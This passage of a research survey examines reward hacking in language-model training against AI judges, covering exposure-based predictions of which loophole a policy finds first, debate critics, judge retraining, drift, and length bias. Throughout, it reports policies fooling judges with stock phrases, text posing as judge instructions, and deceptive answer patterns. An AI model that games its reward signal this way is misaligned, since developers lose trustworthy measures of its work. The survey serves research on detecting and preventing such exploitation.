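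The study covers one task, one prompt and small models. Its judges answered in a single word without reasoning first, and training used no KL penalty to slow the policy down. A program graded the answers for correctness, and a check of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong found that 5.7% were right. Wang also tried to predict depth from measurements taken before training, but on three new judges the chosen predictor did no better than the simple ranking ability in the table.

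### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that never matter. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it. When the policy did so in one experiment the review covers, 94% of outputs became a stock opening phrase. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly onto empty answers.

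Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the winner before training. Their judges compared each answer with a reference answer, which removes the need to solve the problem but doesn't remove every weakness. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as bare claims of correctness and text that poses as an instruction to the judge. For each kind they multiplied the policy's tendency to produce it by the judge's false-positive rate on it. With 256 training answers per step, the expected number of rewarded examples, which they call exposure, is

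$$256 \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

If one kind of bad answer makes up 4% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts 30% of them, training rewards that kind in 1.2% of all answers. If another kind makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts 90% of them, the figure is 0.45%. The policy should learn to produce the first kind sooner, even though the judge is far worse at catching the second.

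Only 19 of about 175,000 samples from the untrained policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell into any of the 14 kinds, which was too few to study. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each kind to the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and rotated these percentages so that a kind's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges.

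In all 12 runs that ended in exploitation, the kind with the highest exposure came first. The false-positive rate alone predicted the winner in six of them, and the policy's tendency alone in two. Six further runs included only two kinds, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictors, and exposure predicted the winner in all six. In four more runs, one kind was blocked by rule, and exposure predicted the replacement or continuing winner in three. Blocking the current winner delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

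Difficult problems turned out to be necessary as well. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that had the added answers and used hard problems, and in none of the 12 on easy ones. In a GRPO group of eight answers where the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets a training signal of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

At $q = 0.2$ this is 1.87, and at $q = 0.64$ it is 0.70. A worthless answer to a hard problem may be the only one the judge accepts, and training then reinforces it strongly.

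A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. This study compared two related judges that scored 0.979 and 0.933 for accuracy on the policy's normal answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the worthless answers. Developers can also overestimate a judge by tuning its instructions on too few examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agreement with human labels was 80% on the small set used for tuning and 52% on the full set.

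Exposure predicts only the first weakness that a policy exploits. In several runs, a different kind of exploit, which the judge accepted more often, later took over. In repeated training, an audit done before the first round therefore soon goes out of date, because each round changes what the policy tends to write. The experiment also gives little evidence about how often exploits would appear on their own. Control runs without added examples showed none in 300 steps, and an audit of 14 known kinds can't cover the plausible wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges.

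### A critic for every answer

A critic that reads each answer could catch errors nobody thought to list. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking is a common name for exploiting the judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The policy began slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

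In each debate, a solver writes a solution and a critic argues against it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. For example, if six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. One policy learns both roles. Developers would use only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic matters only through its effect on the quality of the scores.

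Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on true labels reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Without the critic, accuracy rose, peaked early and then declined while the reward kept increasing, much like the classic curve. This judge reasoned at length before voting and the policy had plenty left to learn, which may be why the policy learned some real mathematics from the judge's scores before it found the judge's weaknesses.

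The larger benefit was that the gains lasted longer. Kenton and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. A third of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of solutions contained text that imitated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Developers without true labels can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful to them than one that reaches it briefly.

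The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on true labels. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on the solver. Slower learning would also delay exploitation, so the critic may not be the only reason the judge stayed reliable for longer.

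Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using new problems did not prevent exploitation either. In runs on a fifth of the data, the solver's ability to persuade the judge carried over to unseen problems better than its mathematical skill did, probably because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on many problems.

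The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured lengthy arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed, in a post with the same title as the paper. If the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions get the same score, so the solver has nothing to learn from. The critic also benefits from going second, because it can tailor its attack to a solution that the solver can no longer change.

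Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. The critic still used bold type, capitals and minor quibbles. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for attacking every solution.

It is also unclear how good critics can become. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on true labels, it learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. That would limit what a critic can add if it knows no more than the judge.

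Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate in 2026 with best-of-n selection, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both sides and weaker models as judges. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary prompted critic removed that effect. Selecting the strongest critiques as well added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. Both results could hold, because best-of-n only selects from answers the original model can already write, while a policy in a long training run has time to learn how to get past a fixed critic.

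### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues describe exploitation as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. On this view, a judge much stronger than the policy should resist exploitation for longer, and every gain in the policy's ability makes a frozen judge less safe. Wang's results favour another explanation, that the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones determines how badly it can be fooled.

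The Google DeepMind experiments can't separate the two explanations. When the team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy began exploiting it sooner. But this change both made the judge worse and widened the policy's lead, so the result fits either explanation. The experiments also showed that more debate can partly make up for a weak judge. When the solver got an extra turn to reply to the critic, accuracy with the weakened judge came close to the level the normal judge reached with a critic alone.

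Wang compared pairings where the two explanations make opposite predictions. The judge's lead is the log-odds of its ranking ability minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's ranking ability | Steps until depth reached 50% | Depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 84% | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 87% | 90 | 41% |
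| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 74% | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 81% | 37 | 65% |

The 3B judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet the small policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner and about twice as deeply. The second pair of rows shows the same pattern. However, the 12 pairings are too few to establish formally that a judge's quality matters more than its lead over the policy.

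All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy they scored. The exception had 0.6 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion, but it solved almost as many problems. Wang saw no sign that its smaller size made matters worse. However, it ended at a depth of 98% and the larger comparison judge at 97%, which left almost no room for a difference. The experiment is good evidence that a lead over the policy doesn't protect a poor judge. It can't show what happens once the policy writes solutions the judge can't follow, which is the case that worries Kenton and colleagues.

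A policy may learn to exploit even a judge much larger than itself. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning showed the familiar rise in proxy score and fall in gold score. A policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a small judge that reasoned first, learned a deceptive pattern of answers that both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b scored highly. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may explain how the policy found weaknesses in a judge it never trained against.

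Judge quality is also hard to measure. Liu and colleagues found that trained judges that reasoned differed only slightly from those that didn't in their agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set, yet the two produced very different policies. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

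An experiment could settle the dispute by training policies from well below to well above the judges' level, each against several judges of different quality. It would also need to retest each judge on the policy's latest answers, because a frozen judge can get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the policy learns which errors pass.

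## Retraining the judge and choosing what each round inherits

Retraining a judge on the policy's latest answers can correct the errors that the policy has been exploiting. But the new judge has errors too, and the policy may learn to exploit those in the next round of tuning. Retraining could therefore stop over-optimisation, postpone it, or replace one kind with another every round. Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these possibilities, and of what each round should keep from earlier rounds.

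### Four rounds with a new judge each time

The policy had 410 million parameters and was trained on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. A new reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) learned from these choices, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Almost every design ran with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was very weak, so over-optimisation could easily appear.

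In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at large distances. Retraining reduced over-optimisation, but a little remained in every design.

This experiment also separates the benefit of fresh labels from that of more labels. In one design, each new judge trained only on the latest comparisons, so the first and fourth judges each had 1,000 labels. The policy still over-optimised much less in round four. Labels on a tuned policy's answers were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the original policy's answers. This design had only four seeds, but the improvement was large.

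### Keeping the old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues compared three sets of training data for each new judge: the latest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of the same size drawn equally from every round so far, and all the comparisons combined. Combining everything worked best, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the original. Its advantage was already clear in round two. The equal sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone.

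By round four, that sample covered as many rounds as the combined set but was a quarter of the size, so most of the advantage seems to come from the number of comparisons. Only the combined set grew past 2,000 comparisons, roughly the minimum Gao and colleagues had found useful.

Old comparisons are also useful when the policy restarts from the original model each round. The policy then begins by giving the original model's answers and changes gradually, so a judge trained only on the latest answers would have few examples similar to the policy's early answers.

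Combining the data from all rounds requires no extra labels, although the judge takes longer to train each round. The benefit also shrinks because each round adds proportionally less data. Round two doubles the total, round three increases it by half and round four by a third. With most designs, the gains levelled off after the third round, when the proxy and gold scores were already close and a new judge had less to correct.

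### Keeping the old judges

Developers can also keep several reward models and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. When the models disagree about an answer, at least one must be wrong, so their average or lowest score gives the policy less to gain from a single model's mistake. Mistakes that they share remain. If each model's error has variance $\tau^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in the average of $k$ models has variance

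$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four models remove 37.5% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than half.

Research on single-round training, which Wolf and colleagues review, is consistent with this. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that averaging the scores helped only a little, and proposed more cautious ways of combining them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ramé and colleagues (2024) averaged the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single network, so there is no need to run several.

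In repeated training, the judges in an ensemble come from different rounds, and the older ones may be out of date. Suppose three old judges add a point for padding, while the latest has learned to subtract one. The average of all four still adds half a point, so the policy keeps padding. Using the lowest score instead would stop the padding, but would also let one outdated judge block a good new kind of answer.

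Wolf and colleagues found that with the smaller reward models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly improved on using the latest judge alone, and neither matched a single judge trained on all the data. With the larger reward models, two methods improved the most, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score. By round four, both came close to the result from the judge trained on all the data, so combining judges may become more useful as the judges get better.

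### Where the next policy starts

The next policy can start from the original model, from the last round's policy, or from an interpolation, which moves the starting weights only part of the way towards the last round's result. Restarting from the original was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the latest weights over-optimised in rounds one and two, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted from the original, with the same data sampling method, improved every round.

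Interpolation improved steadily on average but could not repair the runs that had over-optimised most. It worked much better with the larger reward models, probably because the early rounds did less damage.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A better judge can only reinforce good answers that the policy still gives. If over-optimisation cuts a good kind of answer from 1% of samples to one in a million, a run continuing from that policy has an 82% chance of never producing one in 200,000 samples. A run of the same size that restarts from the original model would produce about 2,000 of them.

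But restarting also discards useful progress, takes more training time, and limits the policy to what it can learn in a single round. The best choice may also differ with larger models or a stronger KL penalty. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, using a gold model leaves out the errors of human raters.

### What average scores hide

A judge can be right on average and still make errors that matter in training. Suppose it scores 2% of answers 5 points too high and the rest 0.1 points too low. Its average error is almost zero, but tuning will push the policy towards the overrated 2%.

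Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. They put both sets of scores on a common scale and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r') + \mathbb{E}\,k(g,g') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,g).$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are randomly chosen proxy scores, $g$ and $g'$ are randomly chosen gold scores, and $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. If the distributions are identical, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

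The discrepancy fell as the policy approached the kind of answers the judge had trained on. It then rose again in every round as the policy moved further away, and it rose fastest in round one. So even in later rounds, when the average proxy and gold scores were close, the judge's errors grew at large distances.

A low discrepancy is less informative because the measure ignores which answer received which score. If the scores are spread symmetrically around their average, a judge that ranked every answer backwards would have a discrepancy of zero. In round four, judges trained only on the latest data had consistently low discrepancies, but judges trained on all the data produced better gold scores.

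### Carrying over only the dataset

Restarting the policy limits the damage that one round can pass to the next. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, went further and carried over only a set of example answers. They studied tasks where both the examples and the comparisons are unreliable, and simulated that unreliability by having small language models supervise larger ones.

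Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, so that it doesn't simply repeat errors from its own training answers.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace up to 15% of the examples with new answers that it prefers.
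4. Fine-tune the pre-trained model from scratch on the updated examples.

This can work with a poor judge. Let $a$ be the share of existing answers that are correct and $b$ the share of new answers that are. When exactly one answer in a pair is correct, let $p$ be the chance that the judge picks it. If correctness is independent between the two answers and there is no limit on replacements, one round changes the accuracy of the dataset by

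$$b(1-a)p - a(1-b)(1-p).$$

When old and new answers are equally accurate, any judge that is right more than half the time improves the dataset's accuracy. With $a=b=0.4$ and $p=0.6$, accuracy rises by 4.8 percentage points.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt compared label refinement with repeated DPO on grade-school maths, database queries and safe instruction-following. Label refinement did better in all four combinations of task and models. DPO improved the initial fine-tuned model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. It over-optimised the unreliable comparisons when the KL penalty was weak, but a strong penalty kept the policy from moving far enough to unlearn errors from the original examples.

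In one round, label refinement moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did, yet improved it, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. When the comparisons were reliable, DPO also improved the model, and weaker penalties worked better.

The team also tested the method with people working under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another worker replaced that answer with the model's correct one. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did.

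These results don't show how much restarting contributed, because DPO continued from the previous round's weights but also used a different training objective and had no 15% limit on what the comparisons could change. The comparisons were essential, since replacing examples without them made the model worse. The method limits how much damage a bad judgment can do, but it doesn't improve the judge. In the simulated experiments, the small model that made the comparisons stayed frozen throughout. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt did not test the method against reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

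### Why retraining can settle in the wrong place

A judge that no longer changes when retrained may still not be as good as it can be. The theory of performative prediction explains why. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A judge affects its own future training data in a similar way, because its scores shape the policy that writes the next set of answers.

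Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ measure its prediction error. Retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is optimal if its error on that data is no higher than the error any other model would have on the data that other model would produce.

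In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on the forecast. The forecast for heads is $0.5+\theta$, and the true chance is $0.5+0.2+0.2\,\theta$. Starting from $\theta=0$, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The best value is 0.333, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, but retraining fits the forecast to the latest flips without accounting for this effect. Here too, improvement nearly stops after three rounds, short of the best forecast.

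In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces gives no reason to change it. Suppose the first judge learns from a few bad examples that clarifying questions deserve low scores. Tuning teaches the policy to stop asking them, so they never appear in later comparisons. Every new judge may be accurate on the answers it sees, even though users would have preferred an assistant that sometimes asks what they mean.

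Even the optimal model in this theory may not be the best judge for training, because "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. A judge could reduce its error by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to rank, whether or not people like them.

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if the error function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions for convergence fails.

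Language model training probably violates these conditions. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change to the reward model can cause a large change in the tuned policy. The effect is largest when the KL penalty is weak, so a stronger penalty should help repeated retraining converge.

In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common when decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A judge could behave similarly if it favours long answers until the policy writes far too much, then favours short ones until the policy writes too little.

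Keeping old data solves this problem. If each new prediction is the average of all outcomes so far, predictions that start at 0 continue with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and converge on one half, the best possible prediction. This may be another reason to combine old and new comparisons, although Wolf and colleagues did not report that judges trained only on the latest data alternated like this.

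### Judges that change during training

Some recent systems update the judge while the policy is training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this at every step on maths problems. Its reward model receives a reference answer alongside the policy's solution. For each update, a rule-based program picks a correct solution, and a language model rewrites it to end with a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

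On a set of test solutions, 96% of those the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all the correct ones. This makes it a good source of correct examples, but if it scored solutions directly, it would give many correct ones no reward.

With a frozen reward model, the policy's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps while its training scores rose to nearly 1. Accuracy kept improving when the reward model was updated, and training scores stayed around 0.5. Yet the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed at about 89.7%, almost the same as before training, so the benchmark didn't measure whatever made the model harder to exploit. It is also unclear exactly how the updates helped, because they used wrong solutions made by rewriting correct ones, not the answers the policy had used to exploit the reward model.

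Critics can also fall behind the policy. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run virtual experiments and search for information. A critic explains what went wrong in an attempt, and the agent tries again. An external reward model scores both attempts, and the critic gets a larger reward when the second is better. Improvements near the top of the scale count for more, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 brings over five times the reward of one from 0.10 to 0.15.

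The agents' typical mistakes changed during training, and updating the critic along with the policy helped. The table compares both systems with training on the outside standard alone, which is the rule-based program for maths and the external reward model for the agents. Scores are averages over five maths benchmarks or four agent tasks.

| Model and tasks | Outside standard alone | With a frozen judge or critic | With an updated judge or critic |
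|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 57.5 | 38.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, maths | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, agent tasks | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, agent tasks | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

In the maths experiments, updating the reward model prevented a collapse but improved on the rule-based program by only about half a point, so using that program directly gave most of the benefit. Updating the critic added much more, perhaps because a critic can give advice that a score can't convey. But Li and colleagues start the critic as an ordinary language model, so a frozen critic is never trained as a critic. A fairer test of whether critics go out of date would train one first and then freeze it. Li and colleagues also warn that errors in the external reward model could mislead both the critic and the policy.

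Other systems change the judge's instructions, which are often a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) illustrates why a fixed rubric may be too narrow. In its test, the policy must write a survey of a research field, but the initial rubric's only criterion is that the survey mention the field's first paper. A poor survey could meet that criterion.

*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write better rubrics for a judge whose weights stay fixed. The rubric writer is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also keeps the judge's weights fixed but introduces new criteria over time. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with six criteria each older one counts for 10%. Keeping old criteria, like keeping old comparisons, is meant to stop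 the policy from losing what it learned earlier.

These systems differ in what ties the changing rubric to an outside standard. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), Rubric-ARM uses preference labels, while others use expert annotations or external checks. The paper's own method needs no outside labels and revises the rubric only when the scores stop distinguishing between answers. That can restore a training signal, but it doesn't ensure that the scores are correct.

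Two reviews doubt that updating the judge is enough without outside information. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops and gradual changes in what the criteria reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that human preference data remains necessary, because a policy and its judge may otherwise settle into exploitation that is harder to detect.

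*EvoRubrics* (2026) takes the opposite view, that competition between the policy and the rubric writer can provide a useful signal without outside supervision. It reports stable rewards and consistent gains. Stable rewards alone would be weak evidence, because a policy and a judge that had converged on the same mistake would also produce them.

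## Drift from round to round

The imagined cooking assistant that stopped mentioning cups had drifted towards metric units. None of its judge's choices was wrong on its own, but together they produced a model its developers didn't want.

Let $h_t$ be the share of the policy's answers after round $t$ that have a feature nobody set out to change, such as giving quantities in grams. The policy has drifted if $h_t$ moves away from $h_0$ and the change builds up because each round starts from the answers or weights of the last.

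A change can count as drift under this definition whatever its effect on quality, so a harmless habit can spread while the proxy and gold scores both rise. Some changes are both drift and over-optimisation, such as answers that keep getting longer after readers have stopped wanting the extra length.

### How a slight preference compounds

If each round multiplies the odds of a habit by $m$, then after $T$ rounds

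$$\frac{h_T}{1-h_T} = m^T\,\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}.$$

A habit found in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99. If the odds double every round, they reach 32 to 99 after five rounds, so the habit appears in 32 of every 131 answers, or 24%.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the habit | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 56% | 91% |

With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that changes every round, a judge that scores answers with some habit just 0.07 points higher doubles the odds of that habit each round. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this judge picks the answer with the habit 51.7% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. A team would need about 3,200 such comparisons for an even chance of distinguishing the judge from a coin toss.

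Drift in the early rounds is also hard to spot in the answers themselves. In a test of 500 answers, the habit would appear about five times before the first round and ten times after it, a difference that often occurs by chance.

Chance alone can also change how common a habit is, but slowly. Suppose that in each round the policy learns exactly the proportions found in 1,000 winning answers. A habit present in half of them would typically shift by about 1.6 percentage points per round in a random direction, or about 3.5 points over five rounds. A large and steady rise therefore suggests that something in training favours the habit.

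If developers remove whatever favoured the habit, $m$ becomes 1 and the habit stays at its current rate. Reducing it from 24% back to 1% would take five rounds that each halve the odds.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most detailed public account of such a habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the team didn't find this especially alarming.

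Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most came from the "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose that told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its average response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

The instructions to be playful could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common with each release. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally favored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

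Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar transfer in reasoning tasks. As reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied on questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions became less varied too.

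Playful answers earned high rewards, and some of them mentioned goblins, so goblins became more frequent in the model's samples. OpenAI then used model-generated samples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

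OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Removing a reward stops further reinforcement, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned, and old samples in the fine-tuning data can teach the habit again. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the words, which doesn't change the model itself.

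OpenAI reports relative increases in goblin mentions, not the share of answers that contained one, and it describes no comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward. It is therefore unclear how much of the spread came from transfer during reinforcement learning and how much from reused samples. It is also hard to say how common such habits are, because Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer.

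### Habits that accompany better answers

The Nerdy reward favoured goblins directly. A habit can also spread when the judge slightly penalises it, as long as it tends to appear in better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a 7-billion-parameter model that they deliberately built so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI".

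GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But in 41% of the pairs used for training, only the chosen answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, at 36% and 1.3%.

A preference label records which answer won but not why. The reward model trained on these labels learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality, and it gave the higher score to the answer containing "AI" in 77% of new pairs with similar content. Tuning with PPO or DPO then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The tuned models' answers also won more comparisons against the starting model's answers, so by this measure quality rose along with the bias.

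The problem can persist even when the judge lacks the bias. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-n selection with these judges still picked answers containing the word more often as $n$ grew, because the better answers tended to contain it. Best-of-16 still raised the share from 11% to 33% when they weakened this correlation, but not when they made it negligible.

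They also tested whether retraining the judge would help. In each of five rounds, they trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far and tuned the initial model against it. Between rounds, they collected comparisons of the best policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts. The bias rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth.

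By then almost every new answer contained the word, so most new pairs had it in both answers and no longer showed a preference for it. But the win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round. The reward model had become less able to reward the bias and the quality that came with it. Restarting from the original model each round didn't prevent the problem, because that model already had the correlation.

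Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking showed a similar trade-off under PPO. With two of them, the share of biased answers never exceeded 0.59 and 0.67, but the policies reached win rates of only 0.64 and 0.70. With the third, the win rate passed 0.9 after every answer contained the word.

"Alignment tampering" does not require intent, although the name suggests it. It requires only that a habit correlate with quality in the policy's own answers. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether correlations this harmful arise in ordinary training.

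### Answers that keep getting longer

Answer length naturally correlates with user preference. Longer answers often contain more information, and Lambert notes that average users find them more thorough and trustworthy. Training against a judge that learned from such preferences pushes the policy toward longer answers in every round.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. The same reward model labelled the answers in every round, and each round's policy became the reference for the next. The average answer on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

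By the third round, this policy won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, or 45.5% after a statistical correction for length. The untuned model's corrected win rate was 17.7%, so the policy's answers seemed to have become much better as well as longer. But it scored below a policy trained with a single round of DPO on two other benchmarks, so part of the change was probably over-optimisation.

Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

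$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta + \alpha\,(|y_{\text{chosen}}| - |y_{\text{rejected}}|)\big).$$

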